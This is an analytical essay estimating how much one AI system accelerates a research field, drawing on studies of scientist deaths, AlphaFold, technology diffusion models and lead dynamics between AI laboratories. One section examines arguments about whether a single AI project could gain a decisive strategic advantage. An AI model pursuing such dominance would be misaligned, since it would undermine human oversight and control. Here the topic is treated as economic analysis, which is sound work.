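Another way to measure replaceability is to see what happens when a field suddenly loses or gains its best people. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly, comparing their co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had lived. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The fall was larger for those who had worked on similar topics to the scientist who died than for those who had only worked nearby, which suggests that they mostly lost a source of ideas.

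*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined 452 eminent life scientists who died young and the narrow subfields in which they had worked. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published much less in those subfields, but everyone else published about 8 per cent more. If non-collaborators write four fifths of a subfield's papers, this rise offsets a fall of nearly a third among the collaborators. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the subfield before.

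The whole subfield's record suggests that the star had been keeping others out, perhaps unintentionally. Data on the collaborators alone would have suggested only that the star was hard to replace. An AI system that gives one group a commanding position could also keep others out, in which case its users' extra output would overstate the overall gain. But the newcomers may have left other subfields to join this one, and the study does not show what those subfields lost.

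Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger disruption, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from 1933, including about 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors. Some departments lost many people and others none, for reasons unrelated to how productive their remaining members were. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that the remaining physicists, chemists or mathematicians published less after losing colleagues in their own department, even excellent ones.

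The departments' own output did fall. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10 per cent of its buildings, and the loss of scientists still had an effect decades later. These results are consistent with one another if a department's output is mainly the sum of what its members do separately. They are weak evidence about the worldwide field, however, because many of those dismissed went on working abroad.

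After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared Americans in specialities where the Soviets had been strong with Americans in other specialities. Those who faced more Soviet competition published less, moved more often to lower-ranked institutions and wrote fewer outstanding papers. The immigrants' papers made up for the shortfall, but there was no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

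The newcomers may still have contributed good work. Universities had a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages, so a new arrival could displace an American even if both had good ideas. A paper count doesn't measure whether the mathematics got better, although Clancy notes that total citations did not change much either. Similarly, if a field's journals, laboratories or computing power cannot expand, a productive AI system will partly displace existing work, as the earlier results on bottlenecks would predict.

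The decades before the collapse are more informative about D, because the two sides had worked in partial isolation. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. A similar split occurred during the First World War, when scientists' citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent as a share of the total. According to research that Clancy describes, the topics the two sides studied drifted further apart in each year of the war. If most discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept finding the same things.

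### AlphaFold

AlphaFold shows how the calculation works for one AI system in one field. Experimenters usually find a protein's structure by crystallizing the protein and firing X-rays at the crystals, which can take months or years. AlphaFold, built by the AI company DeepMind, predicts the structure from the protein's sequence of amino acids. In 2020 its second version entered CASP, a biennial competition to predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method (Jumper et al., 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

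DeepMind's lead of about threefold in accuracy did not last long. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second in the CASP competition, published a system called RoseTTAFold in July 2021, less than eight months after the results. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek et al., 2021) described its accuracy as approaching AlphaFold's. DeepMind published its own method and code on the same day. Outside researchers thus got both systems at about the same time, and without DeepMind's code they would not have waited much longer for one they could use.

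Baker's group did not develop RoseTTAFold independently, though. They had heard DeepMind outline its approach at the competition, and they explored designs that used related ideas. They also knew that the problem could be solved, which may have helped as much as any technical detail. Even with this help, they took eight months to come close to DeepMind's results. Rivals working by themselves would have needed at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer. If other groups had halved their error every two years, cutting it from 2.8 to 0.96 would have taken about three years.

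The number of structures AlphaFold has predicted is a poor measure of how much it has advanced structural biology. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released more than 200 million predicted structures, over a thousand times as many as experimenters had placed in the Protein Data Bank in half a century, but a prediction is less useful than an experiment and most of the predicted proteins interest hardly anyone. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data and found that even some of the most confident ones were wrong in places. Their paper's title calls AlphaFold's predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments without replacing them.

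An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. This may be partly because crystallographers can use a predicted structure to start interpreting their X-ray data, where they previously needed the known structure of a similar protein. But the researchers who adopted AlphaFold may have been more productive or more ambitious to begin with. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole gain, and its users had previously produced half of the field's new structures, the field's output would have risen by only 20 per cent. Researchers would have made part of that gain anyway by using RoseTTAFold instead.

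### How often one development moves a trend by decades

Cases such as AlphaFold are memorable because they are unusual, so it helps to know how often a single development puts a technology far ahead of its previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

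Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Many of these were unreliable, because the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to show where the trend was heading. Only ten events produced a clear jump of a century or more. Large, clear jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and it regards its results as a loose upper limit. Several famous inventions still produced no clear jump. Grace (2020) reports that deaths from syphilis began their fastest fall slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that drew many researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend covered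 just two years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 was remarkable.

The choice of metric changes the count as much as the choice of trends does. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for a short message, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends, many of which came closer to measuring overall performance or value.

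| Development | Metric | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Cost-effectiveness as explosives | none clear |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size, if growth had been exponential | about 400 years |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size, if growth had been accelerating towards a limit in time | 11 to 13 years |

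Jumps are also rarer in fast-moving fields when they are measured in years of progress. A technology that improves by 1 per cent a year needs a sudden gain of only about 10 per cent to jump ten years ahead. If AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a ten-year jump requires a 59,000-fold gain. The lack of such jumps in the two AI trends is therefore weak evidence that single advances in AI are small.

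A large jump can also be one that others would soon have made. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, about four times as fast as the fastest liner, which put the speed of crossing centuries ahead of its trend. But aeroplanes had been getting faster for years and had lacked only the range. Several other crews were preparing to fly for the same newspaper prize. If Alcock and Brown had crashed, someone else would probably have crossed soon afterwards, so D was perhaps a matter of months.

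The *Great Eastern* is the opposite case, with a long D and a small v. By many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, but the *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. In 1866 it laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable, eight years after the first had failed. Most of that delay came from a lack of support, and Grace suspects that the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years.

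## How the system spreads among researchers

The effort share, s, has so far been fixed, which suits a system that one laboratory keeps to itself. But most research tools spread, and most of the field may use a tool by its tenth year even if few did in its first. The threshold formula still works if s changes each year to match the adopters' share of research effort. A system that makes its users 1.3 times as productive adds 0.3 per cent to the field's effort when those users do 1 per cent of the research, and 18 per cent when they do 60 per cent.

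Adopters are easy to overcount. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. If a field's researchers follow the same pattern, and daily users gain 30 per cent and occasional users 5 per cent, the field's effort rises by about 6 per cent. Crediting every user with the full 30 per cent would give 15 per cent. Estimates for firms vary even more. A representative Census Bureau survey found about 17 per cent of US firms using AI in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey with many large corporations in its sample had reported 88 per cent a few months earlier. Estimates of s should give large laboratories more weight than small ones, because they do more of the research.

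### Contagion

The economics of diffusion began with *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a study of how American farmers switched to hybrid maize seed. Griliches fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the adoption figures for each state and district. Three numbers describe each curve: the date when adoption started, its speed, and the level at which it stopped. Griliches explained all three largely by profit. Seed companies developed hybrids first for the areas where they expected to earn most, and farmers switched faster and more completely where hybrids raised their profits most. Griliches (1960) pointed out that combines, corn pickers and other farm machines had spread along similar curves.

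Profit explains why some curves are steeper than others, but not why farmers took years to adopt something profitable. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, offered a simple model and tested it on twelve innovations in four industries. As David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, describes it, people learn of an innovation by word of mouth, much as they catch an infection. If P is the share who have adopted, a random meeting brings together a user and a non-user with a probability proportional to P(1 − P). Adoption then grows at the rate:

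dP/dt = n · P(1 − P)

Here n combines how often people meet with how readily a non-user is persuaded. Growth is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and again at the end, when few non-users are left. If 1 per cent of a field's researchers use a tool now and n is 1 per year, half the field will use it after 4.6 years and 99 per cent after 9.2.

If contagion is the cause, researchers whose colleagues use a tool should adopt it sooner than similar researchers whose colleagues don't, even when the tool's price and quality stay the same. Publicity should also shorten the delay. By 2026 nearly all scientists must have known that AI systems existed, so the information about AI that spreads by contact must be more specific, such as which system works for a particular kind of analysis.

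### Bass's equation

Mansfield's equation cannot explain how the first users appear, because nobody can catch an infection that nobody has. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt without any example to follow. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give his equation and its solution, where F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t:

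dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p) · e^(−(p+q)t)]

The innovation parameter, p, is the rate at which non-users adopt on their own. The imitation parameter, q, measures how strongly existing users influence non-users to adopt. (These parameters are unrelated to the p and q in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.) If p is zero, the equation becomes Mansfield's.

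Commonly quoted averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q come from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications of such models. The table uses these values for a system that makes each user 1.3 times as productive, assuming that the whole field eventually adopts it and that early users do an average amount of research.

| Years after release | Share of researchers using it | Gain in the field's total effort |
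|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 33% | 10% |
| 10 | 81% | 24% |

If λ were 0.5, the field's pace would rise by only about half as much. Adoption is fastest at 6.2 years, when just under half of the field has the system.

These averages may overstate the speed of adoption even for consumer goods. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing research notes, lists average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 in its summary of past studies. With p at 0.0007 and q still at 0.38, only 7.5 per cent of the field would have the system after ten years, and adoption would be fastest after 16.5 years. The notes give 16 years as the typical time to peak sales in developed countries, which fits the lower value of p much better.

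Early data are a poor guide to the right values. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined how estimates for twelve innovations changed as later observations came in. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10 per cent, the estimate of q fell by about 10 per cent and the estimate of p rose by about 15 per cent. An analyst who fits the curve in a system's second year will therefore tend to overstate how much users imitate one another, and will probably underestimate the eventual number of users.

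Software also spreads differently from consumer goods. A factory has to make a refrigerator and a household has to buy it, but a software company can add a new AI system to a program that researchers already use. The system also changes while it spreads. Some extensions of the Bass model that Langrené and colleagues review allow for changing prices, successive generations of a product, or users who give it up. A model of an AI system's spread may need to account for all three within a year.

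Students have adopted generative AI far faster than the consumer-goods curve in the table. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that at one selective American college, the share of students using it for academic work rose from less than 10 per cent before spring 2023 to over 80 per cent by autumn 2024. The curve takes ten years to reach 80 per cent, so p and q would both have to be about five times as large to match this. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) cites a study of administrators, faculty, staff and students at another institution, where AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks. Speeding up the curve by that factor gives 30 per cent adoption after two years and 90 per cent after five.

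Neither study measured research output. A student can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a laboratory that wants AI to run its experiments may have to reorganise its data and equipment first. The Bass curve with faster parameters is therefore a reasonable guide to how many researchers have tried a system, but it will probably predict that they get the full gain sooner than they do.

### Adoption thresholds

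In the contagion model, non-users would benefit from the innovation but haven't yet learned enough about it. David came to doubt this while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain, in the American Midwest before the Civil War. Farmers had heard of the reaper, but it had a high fixed cost and was hard to rent, so it paid only on farms that grew enough wheat. Farmers who grew more wheat bought it first. Others followed once the machine became cheaper relative to harvest wages and Cyrus McCormick had improved his original design.

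Adopting the system therefore pays off only for laboratories above a threshold size. Suppose that adapting an AI system to a laboratory's work costs $40,000 a year in staff time, and that the system saves $5,000 a year per researcher. Adopting it pays off for laboratories with more than eight researchers. If a better version saves $10,000 per researcher, it also pays off for laboratories with five to eight, even though they have learned nothing new. As the threshold falls, adoption rises slowly at first, then quickly while the threshold passes the most common laboratory sizes, then slowly again. David shows that a threshold falling by a constant percentage each year can produce the same logistic curve as word of mouth does in Mansfield's model.

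Hybrid maize also had hidden costs. To get the full benefit, farmers needed more fertiliser and water, and more weed control because these helped weeds grow too. They also needed enough cash to buy new seed after a failed harvest. A fully informed farmer could sensibly decide not to plant it. Similarly, a research group with paper records or little computing power may know exactly what an AI system can do and still have good reason to wait.

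Rapid improvement also gives researchers a reason to wait. In a later version of the model that David developed with a colleague, a firm should buy a machine once the benefit from a year's use exceeds a year's interest on the price plus that year's fall in the price. Baily and colleagues estimate that the price of a given amount of graphics-chip performance fell by 24 per cent a year between 2007 and 2024. If a laboratory were considering buying $40,000 of chips to run AI models itself, and the interest rate were 5 per cent, a benefit of $2,000 a year would justify the purchase at stable prices. If prices were falling by 24 per cent a year, the benefit would have to be $11,600. A laboratory that rents the system avoids this problem, though it may still spend money adapting to a version that will soon be out of date.

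If thresholds are what delay adoption, the groups with most to gain should adopt first, and adoption should jump when prices fall or quality improves. Telling the remaining groups about the system will make little difference.

### Telling contagion from thresholds

A single adoption curve cannot show whether researchers imitate each other or have different thresholds for adopting the system. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003) point out in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* that one can derive the Bass equation from thresholds, without any imitation. So a high estimate of q, the equation's imitation coefficient, is not evidence that users persuade each other.

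Comparing many curves is more informative. Van den Bulte and Stremersch compared the ratio q/p, which determines how pronounced the S-shape is, across 28 countries. The ratio was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, as expected if people buy a product once they can afford it. It was also higher for products with competing technical standards, where buyers have reason to watch what others choose. Both mechanisms seem to matter for consumer durables.

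The college survey offers some evidence for thresholds in AI adoption. If 80 per cent of students were users by the end, about 16 per cent of all students started in autumn 2023, 19 per cent in spring 2024 and 25 per cent in autumn 2024. On a Bass curve that eventually includes everyone, adoption is fastest before half have adopted, but here the largest rise came after the halfway point. Better AI models could explain this by making the tools worthwhile for students who had seen no use for earlier ones. However, the survey relied on students' memories of when they started, and new arrivals may have pushed up the autumn 2024 figure.

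The difference between contagion and threshold adoption affects an estimate of m most when the system improves. Under pure contagion, a better version makes existing users more productive but brings in few new users immediately. With thresholds, k and s rise together. If a new version raises k from 1.3 to 1.6 and the adopting share, s, from 20 to 40 per cent, the system's contribution to total effort quadruples from 6 to 24 per cent, although the gain per user only doubles.

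### Skill that moves with people

Some methods spread slowly because nobody can write down everything a user needs to know. The sociologist Harry Collins described the best-known case in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of scientists trying to build TEA lasers, a type of gas laser. Researchers at a Canadian defence laboratory had published their design, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written information alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and even that did not guarantee success. The builders did not always know which details mattered, so they could not have put them all in a paper.

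Collins called this tacit knowledge. People learn it through contact with someone who has done the work personally, and a random meeting or an email is not enough. The method should therefore spread mainly through visits and job moves, and poorly to groups that have only read about it.

Distance appears to have slowed the spread of AI. In *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) compared US job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 by their distance from the places where researchers had published most AI work before 2007. The share of an area's vacancies that required AI skills grew 17 per cent less for every additional 200 kilometres from the nearest of these places. Among vacancies for software application developers, it grew 27 per cent less.

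Travel times and time zones had no separate effect, which counts against the idea that distance just made collaboration harder. State borders explained a fifth of the effect of distance. Americans are three times as likely to move to a county in their own state as to an equally distant one in another state, so Hunt and colleagues suggest that borders reduced the flow of tacit knowledge by discouraging skilled workers from moving. Their migration data were too coarse to confirm this.

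Few ready-made AI products existed at the time, and the evidence was mixed on whether distance slowed the use of existing applications, as opposed to their development. A modern chatbot requires much less expertise from its users. A lack of tacit skill is therefore more likely to hold back groups that build their own systems or rebuild a laboratory around them than groups that ask a system to check a calculation.

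### What earlier research tools did

Economists have studied several research tools whose availability changed for reasons outside the users' control. Such changes make it easier to separate the effect of a tool from the quality of the people who choose to use it.

BITNET, an early computer network, let American universities exchange messages and files in the 1980s. In *Restructuring Research* (2008), Agrawal and Goldfarb compared universities' connection dates with the authorship of papers in seven engineering journals. Connected universities collaborated more, and mid-ranked universities gained most, largely by working with top-ranked ones. A field can therefore gain from a tool that does little for its leading groups if the tool lets many others contribute.

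Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cell lines and send certified samples to researchers. Some collections moved to these centres for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance. Citations to the papers that first described those materials then rose relative to citations to similar papers. Researchers could already read about the materials, but access to reliable samples made the published knowledge more useful.

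Restrictions on use can limit the spread of an existing tool. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made certain patented, genetically engineered mice easier for academics to obtain. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) found that more new researchers then entered the area and explored a wider range of topics. Academics did not create fewer new kinds of engineered mice, even though they had to share them.

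Research on motion sensing had required expensive equipment and the expertise to run it. In 2010, Microsoft released the Kinect, a cheap motion sensor for video games, and programmers quickly adapted it to other uses. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that the Kinect brought more specialists from other areas into this research, often in teams with generalists who could connect the subjects.

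In these last two cases, much of the change came from people who had not been working on the subject. The formula for m doesn't count them if s includes only existing researchers. However, like the newcomers who entered a subfield after an eminent scientist died, they may have left gaps in other subjects.

### AI among scientists

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI in science, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics studied and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

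As with AlphaFold, the scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the threefold difference is not an estimate of k. The study also covers several decades, so much of the AI in it is older machine learning for analysing data rather than systems that write and reason.

*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) uses the wording of preprints to infer when researchers began writing with a language model, then tracks their output. Adoption was associated with a rise in their output of about a third on one preprint server and more than half on two others. Comparing researchers before and after adoption removes some of the differences between people, but a scientist may start using AI because they have a lot of writing ahead. Among papers written with AI, more complex prose was associated with a lower chance of publication,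 whereas in other papers it had been a sign of quality. Some of the additional papers are therefore probably worth less than the old ones, and the rise is a better measure of faster writing than of faster research.

Hao and colleagues report that the range of research narrowed with AI, whereas it widened after mice and motion sensors became cheaper. They suggest that AI draws scientists towards established questions with plenty of data. A mouse or a sensor lets people collect new data, but a machine-learning method usually needs existing data. The narrowing is small, but it matters for m because crowded topics have more duplicated work and their results are easier to replace. If AI raises a field's effort by 20 per cent but also causes an extra twentieth of all the work to be duplication, useful effort rises by only 14 per cent. Systems that can design experiments or find neglected questions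 might reverse this tendency, although none of these studies tests that.

### Access, copying and know-how in AI laboratories

AI laboratories can benefit from a rival's system by using it, building one as good, or learning how the rival made it. These benefits spread at different speeds and affect the field differently.

Access is the fastest way for a system to spread. A company that sells its system over the internet can raise the productivity of thousands of research groups in a day, but it can also choose its customers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model to selected organisations instead of the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's research staff were already using it in March. While access is this limited, s is little more than the developer's own share of the field, however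 useful the system would be to others.

A company can also deny competitors access to its system. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Leading laboratories may therefore have less access to one another's systems than a university does, but they lose little if their own systems are nearly as good.

Copying the capability takes longer, but the original developer cannot withdraw the result. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable results on many tests. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 and published its parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could download and run it. DeepSeek had benefited from knowing that such a model was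 possible, as the builders of RoseTTAFold had benefited from AlphaFold.

Open models such as R1 allow a rough measurement of the delay. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using its capabilities index, it put the average lag at about three months. The two methods differ too much for the change to be a reliable trend. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, in which case the gap in research usefulness is wider than the gap in scores. Both estimates count from a model's release, but its developer may have been using it for months by then.

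Learning the methods used to build one system matters most for building the next. A laboratory can copy a model's behaviour by training its own model on the first one's answers, without learning how to improve it further. Published papers help, but Collins's laser builders give reason to doubt that papers are enough, because training a large model, like building a laser, involves many decisions that nobody records. Experienced staff take this knowledge with them when they change employers. The leading laboratories recruit from one another, so know-how probably spreads faster among them than to a distant newcomer with the same papers.

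### Sharing speeds up the field and shortens the lead

Suppose a laboratory does 20 per cent of its field's research and has a system that doubles the productivity of anyone who uses it. The table shows what happens, with λ = 1, as the laboratory gives more of the rest of the field access.

| Part of the remaining research that gets access | Adopting share, s | Pace multiple, m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.2 |
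| Half | 60% | 1.6 |
| All | 100% | 2.0 |

The laboratory itself is twice as productive as before in every row, but sharing shrinks its advantage over the others from twofold in the first row to nothing in the last. A company that cares about its position will therefore share less than would be best for the field, unless selling the system earns enough to make up for the lost advantage.

If the laboratory keeps the system to itself, how much research the field loses depends on how soon other laboratories get an equally good one. Until they do, the field works at 1.2 times its old rate when it could have worked at 2 times. A delay of three months loses the equivalent of 2.4 months of research at the old rate, and a delay of a year loses 9.6 months. A short delay limits both the harm from secrecy and the credit that the first system deserves.

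Faster general progress may shorten the lag. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate even if AI progress sped up gradually across the world. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects a central part of that argument. In its example, the leading project makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the other 90 per cent from public work that everyone can use. When general progress speeds up, the leader gets slightly further ahead in discoveries, but the project behind it needs far less time to cover the gap.

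One can test this with a short calculation. Let H be the lead in years, meaning the gap in knowledge divided by the leader's current pace. Let u be the part of the leader's progress that its rivals neither obtain nor match, and let g be the continuous growth rate of the pace. Each year the gap widens by u years' worth of progress at the current pace, while faster progress shrinks the time needed to cross the existing gap. The lead therefore changes at the rate:

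dH/dt = u − gH

If the pace is constant, g is zero and a leader with u = 0.1 gains about five weeks every year. If the pace is rising, the lead, H, moves towards u/g, whatever its initial size.

| Growth in the general pace | Long-run lead, u = 0.1 | Long-run lead, u = 0.5 | Long-run lead, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1 year | 5.2 years | 10.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 7.5 weeks | 8.7 months | 17 months |
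| Tenfold every year | 16 days | 2.6 months | 5.2 months |

So the argument holds under its own assumptions and does not require a dramatic acceleration. With u at 0.1, a three-year lead starts to shrink once the general pace grows by more than about 3.4 per cent a year. If the pace doubles every year, the lead falls from three years to six months within three years. Over the same period, the gap in knowledge grows from three years' worth of progress at the original pace to four.

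The calendar lead is the measure that matters for replaceability, because it is how long the world would have waited for an equal system. A contest between companies or countries may depend more on the gap in knowledge. The review concedes this and leaves open whether a dominant position requires a lead in time or in ideas.

The argument is weaker if the leader's own system causes the acceleration. Suppose the leader makes 10 discoveries a year and takes 90 from public work, while its rival has only the public work and is 300 discoveries behind. The rival needs 3.3 years to reach the leader's present level. If a private AI system lets the leader make 100 discoveries a year, and public work continues as before, the rival will be 400 behind after a year and need 4.4 years to reach the level the leader has by then. The rise in u has lengthened the lead in both discoveries and years.

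The value of u for real laboratories is uncertain, but each laboratory's share of research effort gives a starting point. A company that did 17 per cent of all AI research, as OpenAI may have done at the end of 2025, would produce about 17 per cent of its new ideas itself if it could use everyone else's work, and about 29 per cent if it could use only half of that work. Those figures are upper limits on u under these assumptions, because some of the company's findings leak and its rivals make private discoveries. With u at 0.29 and a pace that doubles every year, the long-run lead would be five months. The company would need a system that made its own researchers much more productive, and that nobody else could match or use, to keep a longer lead.

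## Putting the estimate together and checking it

Suppose a laboratory with a quarter of its field's research effort builds an AI system that makes its researchers four times as productive as they would be with the tools they would otherwise use. That would be a very large gain for one system, since the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 was relative to having no AI at all.

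Researchers now do four times as much, but the laboratory has no more chips for experiments than before. With equal weights on labour and computing power, and an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5, its productivity multiple is:

k = 1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6

If the laboratory keeps the system to itself and λ is 0.7, the pace multiple for the field is:

m = [1 + 0.25 × (1.6 − 1)]^0.7 = 1.15^0.7 = 1.10

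If every laboratory uses the system, m is 1.6^0.7, or 1.39. So the field runs about 10 per cent faster in the first case and 39 per cent faster in the second.

If an equal system would have reached the same users four months later without this one, this system's direct contribution is four months of faster work. That puts the field ahead by 0.4 months of ordinary progress if one laboratory keeps the system to itself, or 1.6 months if everyone uses it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, algorithms would be 4 per cent more efficient in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.

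### Cautious and optimistic versions

Only the delay was measured directly, as the four months between the preview of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The effort share is close to the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the five leading laboratories. The optimistic labour gain of 6 is roughly what Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos 5. The optimistic values for labour's weight and σ come from a rule of thumb by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa uses.

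| Input or result | Basis | Cautious | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort share, s | Inferred from computing power | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Gain in research labour, U | Inferred from staff surveys | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Weight of labour | Assumed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| σ | Assumed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| λ | Assumed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Delay until an equal system | Measured for one earlier system | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
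| Productivity multiple, k | Calculated | 1.13 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Field's gain in pace, one laboratory | Calculated | 0.9% | 10% | 50% |
| Field's gain in pace, all laboratories | Calculated | 6% | 39% | 168% |
| Head start, one laboratory | Calculated | half a day | 0.4 months | 4 months |
| Head start, all laboratories | Calculated | 4 days | 1.6 months | 13 months |

The results range from half a day to more than a year. The true values of the six inputs are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges, so the outer columns are closer to limits than to likely outcomes. Changing one input at a time, while keeping the others at their central values, shows which inputs matter most.

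| Input changed | Range | Gain in pace, one laboratory | Gain in pace, all laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort share, s | 0.15 to 0.30 | 6 to 12% | 39% |
| Gain in research labour, U | 2 to 6 | 6 to 12% | 22 to 46% |
| Weight of labour | 0.3 to 0.55 | 5 to 12% | 20 to 45% |
| λ | 0.5 to 1 | 7 to 15% | 26 to 60% |
| σ | 0.3 to 1 | 6 to 17% | 22 to 62% |

Who gets the system matters more than any of these changes. Giving it to every laboratory nearly quadruples the gain in pace. Similarly, lengthening the delay from two months to eight quadruples the head start.

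Of the other inputs, σ matters most. At the central σ of 0.5, k cannot exceed 2, so raising U from 4 to 12 would increase k only from 1.6 to 1.85. Finding out how far good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips would therefore improve this estimate more than a better survey of researchers would.

### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is that better AI systems speed up AI research, which in turn produces better systems. The strength of 0.56 for this loop, based on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, rests on treating the staff's fourfold gain as a gain in total research effort. If that gain raises total effort only 1.6-fold, as in the central case, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 3 per cent to effort, and the loop's strength is about 0.19.

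A feedback loop that weak changes little in four months. The head start of 1.6 months is slightly too high because a field that moves faster also reaches harder problems sooner. Without feedback, if the return to research, r, is 1 and efficiency triples each year, the head start is about 1.3 months and then halves every 11 months. Feedback with a strength of 0.19 barely changes the initial head start but lengthens the halving time to about 13 months. If the loop were strong enough to sustain itself, the head start would grow instead of fading, and the central estimate would be far too low.

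The estimate also assumes that researchers get the full benefit on the first day and that rivals do not change their budgets in response. Slow adoption is the more serious problem when the delay is short. If laboratories needed two months to adapt to either system, the head start would be the same size but arrive two months later. If they needed two months for this system but could adapt to the rival one at once, half of the head start would disappear.

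### The record of AI capabilities

AI has taken on research work much faster than progress in capabilities has sped up. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development within six months, and by August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. If AI's share of the work measured research speed, progress should have become many times faster.

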